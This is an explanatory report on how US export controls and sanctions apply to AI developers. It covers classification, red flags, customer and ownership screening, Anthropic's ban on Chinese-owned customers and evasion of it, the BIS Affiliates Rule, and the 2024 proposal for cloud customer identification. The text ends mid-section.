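# Export control and sanctions compliance at AI developers

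## What the rules require and what a compliance program does

Export controls restrict sending goods, software or technology to certain places, people or uses. Sanctions ban dealings with named persons, or with whole countries or territories. Both predate AI. Before the War of 1812, the US Treasury was already administering sanctions against Britain for harassing American sailors, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Companies that build large AI models now fall under both bodies of law because they buy chips that the US government controls, rent or sell computing power, sell access to customers around the world, and hold model weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it). A compliance program is the people, procedures and records a company uses to decide who may have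 the chips, computing power, model access and weights.

Two agencies matter most in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A single order can violate both the EAR and sanctions.

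### Export controls

Whether a company needs permission to export generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).

Control classification is the technical job of establishing what an item is under the export rules. Someone who understands the product compares its specifications with the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items, and finds its export control classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Certain model weights also have an entry, 4E091, although BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that created it. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99. Under the EAR, "item" means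 commodities, software and technology. The definition excludes services, which is one reason lawyers have argued for years over whether renting someone time on a chip is an export.

Once it has the number, the company looks up the destination in a country chart. If the chart shows a requirement, the company needs either a license, which is BIS's authorization for a particular export or other regulated activity, or a license exception, which is a standing authorization for anyone who meets its conditions. Most items need no license, according to BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines*. The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. A US chip can need a license when a dealer resells it from Singapore to Malaysia, or when one company in China transfers it to another.

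An item's recipient and use are harder to check than its specifications and destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that may not receive specified items without a license. It also imposes end-use controls, which are license requirements based on what an item will be used for, whatever the item or destination. Long-standing controls cover weapons of mass destruction, and newer ones cover supercomputers and advanced chip production in China. *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, stresses that these requirements can reach even EAR99 items. For example, an ordinary laptop can need a license if the seller knows it is for a missile program.

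The law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the text that BIS publishes, the rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. BIS's *Deemed exports* page explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or people who have become citizens. An AI developer with many foreign researchers therefore has to consider export rules when it hires and when it sets file permissions. For example, an engineer on a work visa who opens a controlled design file may have received an export. BIS advises companies to catalogue their controlled technology and the foreign nationals on staff, and to write a plan that prevents those employees from accessing the technology where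 there is no license.

BIS sometimes imposes a license requirement outside the published rules by sending one company an "is-informed" letter about specified transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS usually writes to a US exporter about semiconductors or chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese buyers, keeps the letter private, and often follows it with a public restriction. A June 2026 order to the AI developer Anthropic was probably an is-informed letter. A company can prepare for such a letter only by making sure it can quickly find the affected customers and stop serving them, because the requirement doesn't appear in the published regulations.

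### Knowledge and red flags

Many of these duties depend on what the company knows. BIS defines knowledge broadly in the EAR, to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded or willfully avoided facts, which lawyers call willful blindness. The test has been in the EAR since 1996. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, US foreign bribery law has used the same test since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking about it.

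*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "know your customer" guidance, generally lets an exporter rely on what the customer has told it unless there is a red flag, meaning a sign of possible diversion or forbidden use. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Once a red flag turns up, the company has to inquire, and the sale can go ahead if the inquiry explains it. Otherwise, the company should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

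A company may not deliberately keep itself ignorant, for instance by telling its sales team to stop customers from mentioning their end use. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a support engineer reads in a ticket that a customer's servers are in Shenzhen, the company may be treated as knowing it too, even if no lawyer ever sees the ticket.

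In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with using ALX Solutions, a California exporter, to send AI chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the complaint alleges that the defendants formed the company 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips, labelled the chips EAR99, named freight forwarders as the final customers, and took payment from firms that were not listed as receiving anything. These are examples of red flags in the chip trade, and most of them would have been visible without secret intelligence. A supplier could have looked up when the company was founded, and a bank could have seen who was paying.

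A company can violate some EAR rules without knowing it. For example, BIS can fine a company that ships a 3A090 chip to China without the required license, even if an employee misread the spec sheet.

### Sanctions and strict liability

Export controls apply mainly to items, while sanctions apply mainly to people. US sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. They prohibit almost all dealings with their targets, services as well as shipments, so providing a target with an ordinary chatbot subscription is enough to violate them.

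OFAC's main tool is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List, which contains thousands of names. US persons may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person. The same rules apply to companies in which listed persons own a large enough share. Other programs cover whole territories, such as Cuba and North Korea, or single sectors of an economy. Many programs named after a country target only listed people. The same questions apply as for export controls, but "to whom" and "where" nearly settle a sanctions case, while "what" and "for what" matter mainly because OFAC exempts or licenses some activities.

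Civil liability under IEEPA is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that a transaction was unlawful. The statute's text in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions rule and allows a civil penalty against "any person who commits an unlawful act", without mentioning that person's state of mind. The word "willfully" appears only in the criminal penalty. Strict liability also has a practical justification, because a rule that punished only knowing violations would reward companies for not checking. OFAC does consider the circumstances before it sets a penalty, as the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) points out, so an innocent mistake draws a smaller penalty than a cover-up.

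Foreign companies can also be liable, because causing a US person to commit a violation is itself a violation. In May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to pay $275 million over gas that a Dubai trader had sold it as Omani and Iraqi. According to OFAC (2026), the company should have realized from red flags that the gas came from Iran, and its purchases caused US financial institutions to take part in the trade.

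The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed amount, which eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists as $377,700 under IEEPA and $374,474 under the Export Control Reform Act. White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep these 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left no October 2025 price data for adjusting them. For willful violations, both statutes, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, allow a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

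For a seller of cheap subscriptions, the maximum penalty per violation is the fixed $377,700, because twice a $20 monthly fee is only $40. Twelve monthly payments from one blocked customer could in theory expose the seller to about $4.5 million. OFAC's actual penalties in such a case would be a tiny fraction of this, but the theoretical maximum helps explain why developers screen customers who pay them almost nothing.

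British and EU rules broadly resemble the American ones, with some differences that matter to a developer working across borders. Since 2022, the British Treasury's sanctions office, like OFAC, has been able to impose civil fines for breaches of financial sanctions without proving knowledge or suspicion. EU sanctions regulations typically protect a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching them. EU member states handle licensing and penalties, so practice varies by country. Both Britain and the EU control listed dual-use technology and certain dangerous end uses. Neither has a general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so sharing a file with a foreign colleague in the same office is not normally an export there.

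### The parts of a program

Neither OFAC nor BIS requires most companies to have a compliance program. The agencies penalize violations, but having a program can count in a company's favor when one occurs. According to *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, OFAC may reduce a penalty if the company had an effective program at the time of the violation, and may consider the program when deciding whether a case is "egregious", the category that allows the largest penalties. OFAC has often counted the lack of a program against a company. BIS gives similar credit for a program, according to its *Export Compliance Toolkit*.

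OFAC's framework has five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. BIS's guidelines have eight elements: management commitment, risk assessment, export authorization, recordkeeping, training, audits, handling violations, and maintaining the program. The two lists are nearly the same. The main difference is that BIS splits OFAC's "internal controls" into separate elements.

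The general elements of a compliance program are much the same at any company, so the details are more useful, including who reports to whom. BIS warns against putting the sales department in charge of compliance, or placing compliance so low in the company that it can't reach the officers. OFAC wants compliance staff to have a direct line to senior management, and wants the program to oversee senior management too.

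BIS recommends that a compliance program let every employee place a hold on a questionable transaction, and that written guidance name the people who may release it. Placing a hold is deliberately easier than releasing one, because a wrong release may be a violation that can't be undone, while a wrong hold usually just delays the transaction and annoys the customer.

The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years. Since March 2025, OFAC has required companies to keep sanctions records for ten years, which is also how long the government has to bring a sanctions case. BIS also suggests keeping some records that no rule requires, such as the technical reasoning behind a classification and the name of the person who decided it, because they help prove that the company took care.

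BIS also advises companies to check the program itself through a risk assessment and a full internal audit at least once a year. Auditors should interview staff at all levels, compare what people do with what the written procedures require, and return within a year to check whether the company has fixed the problems. When a company learns of a weakness, OFAC expects it to put a temporary control in place immediately and keep that control until the company has found and fixed the root cause.

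Companies may have to rely on their own compliance programs more than they used to. Penalties for export violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry.

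### One order from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a freight company in the United Arab Emirates signs up for a business account with a US AI developer. It pays $50,000 in advance for a year of access to a hosted model and will install the developer's client software on its own machines.

At sign-up, the developer runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, collecting the customer's legal name, address, owners, source of payment and intended use. The developer's staff have already classified the client software and filed their reasons, so they don't have to repeat this for each sale.

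A compliance program also includes restricted-party screening, which compares customers, owners and partners with government lists of restricted persons. Most of this screening is automated. The Consolidated Screening List, a free public tool, searches lists from Commerce, State and Treasury together. BIS advises screening when an order arrives and again before the export. A subscription has no single moment of export, and OFAC updates its lists often, so in practice the developer has to keep rescreening existing customers.

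Suppose the software flags the freight company as a possible match because its name closely resembles that of a shipping firm on the SDN List. The account goes on hold, and an analyst compares addresses, registration numbers and known aliases, and perhaps asks the customer for documents. Many alerts end here, because plenty of companies have similar names. If the analyst can't clear the alert, the case goes to the sanctions compliance officer, and the salesperson who brought in the order has no say in the decision.

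OFAC sets out three possible decisions. If the customer really is the listed firm, the developer must block. Refunding the $50,000 and closing the account would be a violation, because the money is now blocked property. The developer must put it in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States, where the customer still owns it but can't use it. If no blocked person is involved but the customer plans to use the service from somewhere like an office in North Korea, the developer rejects the transaction but doesn't freeze any money. If the match was false, or OFAC has licensed the activity, the developer may proceed. The developer must report a block or a rejection to OFAC within 10 business days, and report blocked property again every year by September 30.

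A transaction can still raise red flags after the customer's name clears screening. For example, the payment might come from a Hong Kong trading company with no apparent connection to the customer. Because the client software is subject to the EAR, the developer has to resolve that red flag before delivery, so it asks why this company is paying. A good explanation would be that the payer is the customer's parent company and the two share a treasury. The developer would verify this and proceed. If it gets no good explanation, it refuses the order or takes the matter to BIS.

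Whatever the outcome, someone records the alert, what the analyst compared, who made the decision and why, because an investigator reviewing the case six years later will have little other evidence.

Suppose the analyst got it wrong, and an audit eighteen months later finds that the freight company was the listed firm under an old name. The developer cuts off service, blocks any remaining money, searches for other accounts missed for the same reason, and decides whether to tell OFAC before OFAC finds out. Such voluntary disclosure lowers the starting point for the penalty under OFAC's enforcement guidelines. If the case is not egregious and the $50,000 payment counts as one violation, the starting point is $25,000 with disclosure, half the value of the transaction, and $100,000 without. In an egregious case, it is up to half the statutory maximum with disclosure and up to the full maximum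 without. OFAC then adjusts the figure up or down for other factors.

BIS has a separate disclosure procedure. A company that knows an item was exported unlawfully may commit another violation by servicing or upgrading it, so it also has to ask BIS for permission before doing anything further with the item.

### Where an AI developer meets the rules

A developer can meet these rules in four different roles, and a large one is often in all of them at once.

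- As a buyer of chips, it is the customer whom somebody else has to check. Sellers may want a statement of end use, and Morrison Foerster advise suppliers to confirm that a buyer has the power, cooling and floor space for the chips it has ordered. If the developer then sends the chips to its own data center abroad, it becomes the exporter.
- As a tenant or seller of computing power, it uses other companies' chips or lets others use its own. BIS treats some cloud services for training advanced models as a red flag when the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters outside a set of listed countries. On November 16, 2026 it also issued a rule on remote access to computing power through certain foreign data centers, as the law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).
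- As a holder of weights, it has to know who can copy them and where the copies are, and that includes its own foreign staff and its servers overseas.
- As a seller of model access, it has by far the most customers and knows the least about each one. Sanctions weigh most heavily here, because they cover services without any argument about what counts as an item.

All of this is compliance, the work of deciding whether a given act is permitted. Risk management is the work of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and deciding whether that is acceptable. The two are easy to confuse because compliance manuals often use the word "risk". When OFAC recommends a risk assessment, it means the risk that the company will violate OFAC's regulations and damage its business and reputation. The officials who write the rules mostly judge how much harm a customer might do with the product,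 and the company applies their judgment. A sanctions check would therefore clear a biologist in Ohio who had a clean record but planned to kill people, and reject a schoolteacher in Pyongyang who wanted help with a lesson plan.

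## Screening customers by country, name and ownership

The checks described so far mostly compare customers with government lists. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began turning away companies that were on no government's list. Its terms already barred the use of Claude in unsupported countries, such as China, but some Chinese companies had kept their access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

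Checking ownership is harder than checking names. Governments publish lists of sanctioned companies, but nobody publishes a complete list of companies with Chinese majority owners, so Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers. It had more than 300,000 business customers at the time, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), which drew on the news agency AFP.

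### Anthropic's reasons and the expected cost

Companies under Chinese control face laws that can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic's main argument was that these companies would struggle to refuse, even if they operated abroad and their staff objected. It also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that ended up serving foreign militaries, and about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic added that these companies could use Claude to compete with American and allied technology firms. This concern is at least partly commercial, and a sanctions officer would have no reason to consider it.

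Dawn reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had reported annualized revenue of over $5 billion in August 2025. If the executive meant a yearly figure, the loss was probably between 2% and 6% of revenue. The executive expected some of that business to go to competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The ban also applied to customers who used Claude through a cloud provider.

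Early critics mostly questioned whether the rule would achieve much. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest because Chinese groups were already choosing local models. The Decoder expected the rule to have a real impact in China only once training runs on advanced chips were much larger than those possible on Chinese hardware.

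Later reports suggest that Chinese demand for Claude was stronger than this, since large companies allegedly went to some trouble to get around the ban. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to do so. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists Microsoft's Azure cloud and virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, among the alleged routes. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

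In November 2026 Russian media reported a "new" ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the supported-regions page dated November 12 was identical to the one from May. The rules exclude three groups:

- anyone who tries to use Claude from inside an unsupported region;
- businesses incorporated in such a region, along with their staff, wherever the staff happen to work;
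- businesses elsewhere whose controlling shareholders, whether individuals or organizations, come from such a region, even if they own the shares through other companies.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the ownership test as one of majority ownership or control. The 2025 announcement gave a percentage only for shares held by companies. The current rules also count shares held by individuals, which can change whether a startup passes if its founder lives in Shanghai.

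### What the law requires and what companies chose

Most of this policy goes beyond what the law requires. A US company may generally sell a chatbot subscription to a Chinese-owned business in Singapore if no blocked person is involved and the seller doesn't know of a forbidden end use.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* treat legal prohibitions separately from the company's own policy on supported regions. One clause forbids customers from providing access where US or other applicable law prohibits it, and specifically mentions persons and countries under US sanctions. Another makes the regions policy part of the contract. If Anthropic reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving a customer, it may terminate the contract immediately. If the customer has only broken the regions policy, Anthropic may suspend access immediately but must give 30 days' notice before terminating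 the contract.

The difference between Anthropic's own policy and sanctions law matters more inside the company. Anthropic could exempt a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore from its policy without anyone's permission, but it would need a license from OFAC to serve a hospital on the SDN List. If an analyst misses a Chinese parent company, Anthropic has failed to apply its own policy, whereas it may owe a penalty if the analyst misses a blocked person. A customer's promise to obey sanctions law helps Anthropic cut that customer off, but Anthropic is still strictly liable for its own violations.

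Companies' country lists also reflect both the law and their own choices. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia are not among the few places under a near-total US embargo, although in 2024 OFAC barred some cloud services for business software in Russia. But OpenAI omits all three from the country list for its API, the interface through which developers use its models. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* also omitted them as of April 2026.

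OpenAI supports 13 countries that Anthropic does not, including Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Sudan and Yemen. Both companies are American and subject to the same sanctions, so the law can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have found these countries too risky or too small to be worth the screening work.

A list of countries is also too coarse for sanctions that cover only part of a country. OpenAI offers its services in Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the Russian-occupied regions under US embargo. A developer that checks only the country field in a billing address would miss a customer in Crimea who entered "Ukraine".

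Other developers' published rules mostly concern location and compliance with the law. Google publishes a list of regions for its Gemini API. Microsoft and xAI put general export and sanctions clauses in their customer contracts. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models for download, so it can't cut off users the way a hosted service can, and under its license it relies on them to follow trade law. The Llama 4 license of 2025 also withholds the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union, but this headquarters test is unrelated to sanctions. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, Cook called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

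From November 20, 2026, OpenAI requires approval for third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models, EconoTimes reports. These include model routers, which pass customers' requests on to several developers' models. Without the router's help, a developer may see only one large business account when thousands of people are using it. The platforms must also meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

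Part of what Anthropic chose in 2025 now has a legal counterpart. Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

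### How OFAC counts ownership

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself isn't on any list. OFAC adds together the holdings of all blocked persons, including owners who don't know each other or are under different sanctions programs.

OFAC's 50 percent rule covers ownership only. A company is not blocked merely because a blocked person owns 49% of it and picks its whole board, although OFAC advises caution in dealing with such a company. British sanctions law applies if a sanctioned person owns more than 50% of a company or controls it. Anthropic's test is closer to the British one.

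To check indirect ownership, an analyst has to start at the top of the chain and decide at each level whether the company is blocked, because OFAC does not simply multiply percentages down the chain. Suppose a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. The person's stake in B is only 25% by multiplication, but OFAC treats B as blocked because A is itself blocked and owns half of B. If the person's share of A falls to 49% and no other blocked person has a stake, A stops being blocked and its shares in B no longer count.

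### The BIS Affiliates Rule

Traditionally, BIS applied the Entity List only to the organizations named on it. A legally separate subsidiary could receive goods without a license, although its parent's listing was a red flag. This left a gap, because a listed company could set up a new subsidiary in a few days and BIS might take months to list it.

BIS closed the gap with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. The rule applied the same restrictions to foreign companies in which listed entities together owned 50% or more. It covered owners on the Entity List, a separate list of military end users, and parts of the SDN List. If a company had several listed owners, the strictest of their license requirements applied. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but not its percentage had to determine the percentage or get a license.

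The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on November 5, 2026, keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027. The headline of DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce between the US and China.

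BIS gave no reason in the notice for choosing two months. It says it will consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule in future rulemakings, so the rule might return in a different form. Companies learned of the extension only days before the old deadline, so a developer that wanted to be ready had to have collected its customers' ownership data by then. Keeping that data current would be wise, since the next deadline is about five weeks away and any further extension could also come at the last minute.

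### The tests on one company

Suppose a software company in Singapore has three shareholders. Company A owns 30%, company B owns 25%, and the founder, who lives in Singapore, owns 45%. A second Singapore company has two shareholders: a foreign company, which owns exactly 50%, and a local founder, who owns the rest.

The table shows how each test treats them. In the OFAC column, the foreign owners are on the SDN List. In the BIS column, they are on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule is back in force. In the Anthropic column, they are headquartered in China, whether or not they are on any list.

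| Foreign ownership | OFAC | BIS Affiliates Rule | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | Blocked, because the total is 55% | License required | Barred, because the total is a majority |
| Exactly 50% | Blocked | License required | No majority; barred only if the owner has control |

All three tests cover the first company only because they add the two holdings together. For Anthropic's test, adding them is an interpretation, but a natural one, because the 2025 announcement refers to ownership by "companies" in the plural.

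The difference between "50% or more" and "more than 50%" can matter a great deal for the second company. Anthropic would have to look at voting rights, board seats and shareholder agreements to decide whether the Chinese owner has control. If that owner is also on the SDN List, the company is blocked regardless of who controls it, and Anthropic can't lawfully serve it.

The results differ even more with other owners. If A and B are ordinary Chinese companies on no list, OFAC and BIS have no objection to the first company's ownership, but Anthropic still bars it. If A is Chinese, B is from Dubai and both are on the SDN List, the company is blocked, even though Chinese owners hold only 30% and Anthropic's majority test isn't met. If the founder of the first company moves to Shanghai, shareholders in unsupported regions will hold at least 45%, and a majority if either A or B is Chinese.

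Which rules apply also depends on what the customer is buying. OFAC's rule covers nearly anything, including a chatbot subscription or a chip. The Entity List covers items subject to the EAR, so the Affiliates Rule would affect a shipment of servers or a software download, but it wouldn't by itself forbid answering the company's questions through a hosted model. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a seller of servers can deal with the first company without an Entity List license if the company isn't listed itself. The seller still has to treat A and B as red flags and find out where the servers are going.

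### False matches and missed matches

Screening software scores each customer by how closely its name resembles a name on a list. The company decides how high the score must be for a person to review the match.

Even a good screening system produces mostly false alerts, because very few customers are on a list. Suppose a developer screens one million customers, of whom 100 are listed. The software finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, about 5,000 customers. Fewer than 2% of its alerts are then correct. At 20 minutes per alert, the developer needs about 1,700 hours to review them, which is most of a year's work for one analyst. The developer could save time by requiring a higher match score, but it would then probably miss more than five listed customers.

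Screening software sometimes misses simple matches. In 2019 Apple agreed to pay OFAC about $467,000 after it hosted apps from a blocked Slovenian developer. Its software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the SDN List. In 2020 Amazon settled a case in which, according to OFAC, its system failed to recognize that an address in "Yalta, Krimea" was in Crimea. The system had also missed several hundred correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List.

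Microsoft's case is the closest of these to an AI developer's situation, because Microsoft sells cloud services and was already investing heavily in AI when it settled. In April 2023 it agreed to pay OFAC almost $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019. A related BIS penalty brought the total to more than $3.3 million. Microsoft had sold software licenses and services that ended up with blocked Russian companies and with users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria. An AI developer could make any of the same mistakes, though the case was mostly about ordinary software and so doesn't show how OFAC would treat access to an AI model.

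Many of the sales went through resellers, who didn't always tell Microsoft who the final customers were. The screening missed companies that were blocked only because of their owners. It also missed listed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, even though many customers in Russia and China had filled in their details that way. Microsoft held addresses and tax numbers that might have revealed some of these customers, but the system didn't combine the separate databases that held them. OFAC also found that after Microsoft rejected one subsidiary of a blocked company, some employees in Russia placed its orders under a different name, which better matching software would not have prevented.

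Microsoft discovered the violations and disclosed them voluntarily, and OFAC judged the case non-egregious. The sales were worth about $12 million, so the OFAC penalty was roughly a quarter of their value.

### Hidden owners and identity checks

A company can pass every name check and still have a hidden owner. Anyone can buy a company's list of shareholders from Singapore's business registry, but the register of the people who ultimately control companies isn't public. If the main shareholder is a holding company in an offshore jurisdiction that publishes no shareholder list, the developer has to ask the customer or pay a data firm for an estimate. Even an accurate shareholder list is misleading when it names nominees, who hold shares on someone else's behalf. Ownership also changes, and a customer that was 48% Chinese-owned when it signed up may be 52% after its next funding round.

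These problems affect all three tests, but they are worse for Anthropic's. A bank that asks about sanctioned owners is looking for fairly few people, many of whom data firms already track. Anthropic needs to know about any majority owner from any unsupported region, including thousands of companies that nobody has had a reason to investigate. A customer who opens an account under a false identity can defeat both name and ownership checks.

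Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, and may ask a user for a government ID and a selfie. Several users have complained of wrongful bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) quotes users who said Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported inconsistent results for Chinese passports. One user passed a review on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12, while others kept their access.

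If these accounts are accurate, some of the bans may be false matches. A passport shows citizenship, while Anthropic's published rule for individuals depends on where they are and whom they work for. A Russian programmer who lives in Berlin and works for a German company should be eligible. But Anthropic may have had other evidence, such as logins from Moscow, and the passport may only have prompted a closer look. People who lose their accounts are much more likely to post about it than people who pass, so the complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens.

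### Who does the screening

There is little public evidence about who makes these decisions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says that a Safeguards Team runs the detection and monitoring used to enforce it, and that the policy applies to customers who come through cloud providers and authorized resellers. The regions policy is a separate document. The same team may well handle both, with lawyers deciding the sanctions cases, but the usage policy doesn't confirm this or say whom the team reports to.

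Job advertisements can show that a developer wants to hire a sanctions lawyer or an export control specialist, and sometimes whom that person would report to. They are weak evidence about the existing team, and they can't show whether that team can stop a sale when the sales department objects.

An outsider could judge a screening program better from its results than from an organization chart. They would want to know how many customers the company checked, how many it refused, how many refusals it reversed, and how many barred customers it found later. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or account closures as of November 12, 2026.

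## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed to collect figures of this kind from companies that rent out computing power. Each company would have had to report every year how many customers it had, how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and when it would shut those accounts down. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the rental of servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. A startup that trains a model on rented chips is an IaaS customer, but someone who chats with a hosted model is not.

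The proposal grew out of two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* explains that traffic from such a server looks domestic, and that the hackers can abandon the account before anyone investigates it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities too.

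These duties would have added to existing export controls and sanctions, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* expected compliance staff to recognize much of the language, but called the identification and recordkeeping duties unique. The proposal would also have made the lack of a compliance program a violation in itself, with the same maximum penalties as a breach of sanctions under IEEPA, whereas OFAC and BIS only give credit for having one.

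### What providers would have had to do

The proposal would have required each provider to write a customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, sets minimum requirements for every foreign customer. Before opening an account, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and source of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also have to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account.

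The provider would have needed the same details for each beneficial owner, meaning any individual who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. In the Singapore software company from the ownership tests above, two companies held 30% and 25% and the founder held 45%. The provider would have had to identify the founder and probably the people behind both companies. A large stake would not have barred any of them, because the purpose was to know who they were.

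The provider would then verify these identities through documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would have to specify in its program when it would refuse, restrict or close an account because verification had failed. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

The proposal would have exempted American customers from verification, but only after the provider had used reasonable diligence to establish that they and their owners were American. In practice, a provider would have had to ask every customer, since foreign hackers can claim to be American.

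Many customers buy cloud services through resellers, and the reseller may be the only company that knows the customer's name. The proposal counted American resellers as providers themselves, but let them adopt their supplier's program. American suppliers would have had to make sure that each of their foreign resellers had a written program, and to give that program to Commerce within ten days of a request. If a foreign reseller failed to fix a known problem, the supplier would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

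Providers would have certified their own programs and their foreign resellers' programs to Commerce every year. Each certification would have described the tools the provider used to verify identities and to detect malicious activity and the training of large models. Commerce could then have conducted its own assessment or requested an audit.

A provider could be exempted from the identification duties if Commerce approved its program to deter abuse. The provider would have to look for red flags in customers' behavior, respond to them, and get a senior manager or the board to approve the program. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat data with other providers. The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training, and Commerce could revoke it at any time.

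Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could impose "special measures", which resemble sanctions. These could ban or restrict accounts for a named foreign person who repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or for anyone in a country where many people did so. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal was inconsistent about timing. Under the preamble, measures would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the rule's text, no provider would have to act for 180 days.

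### Recognizing a dangerous training run

Cloud providers would have to report any transaction they knew of that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model that might help someone carry out cyberattacks or other malicious activity online. They would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the training's start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights. They wouldn't have to stop the training or wait for permission.

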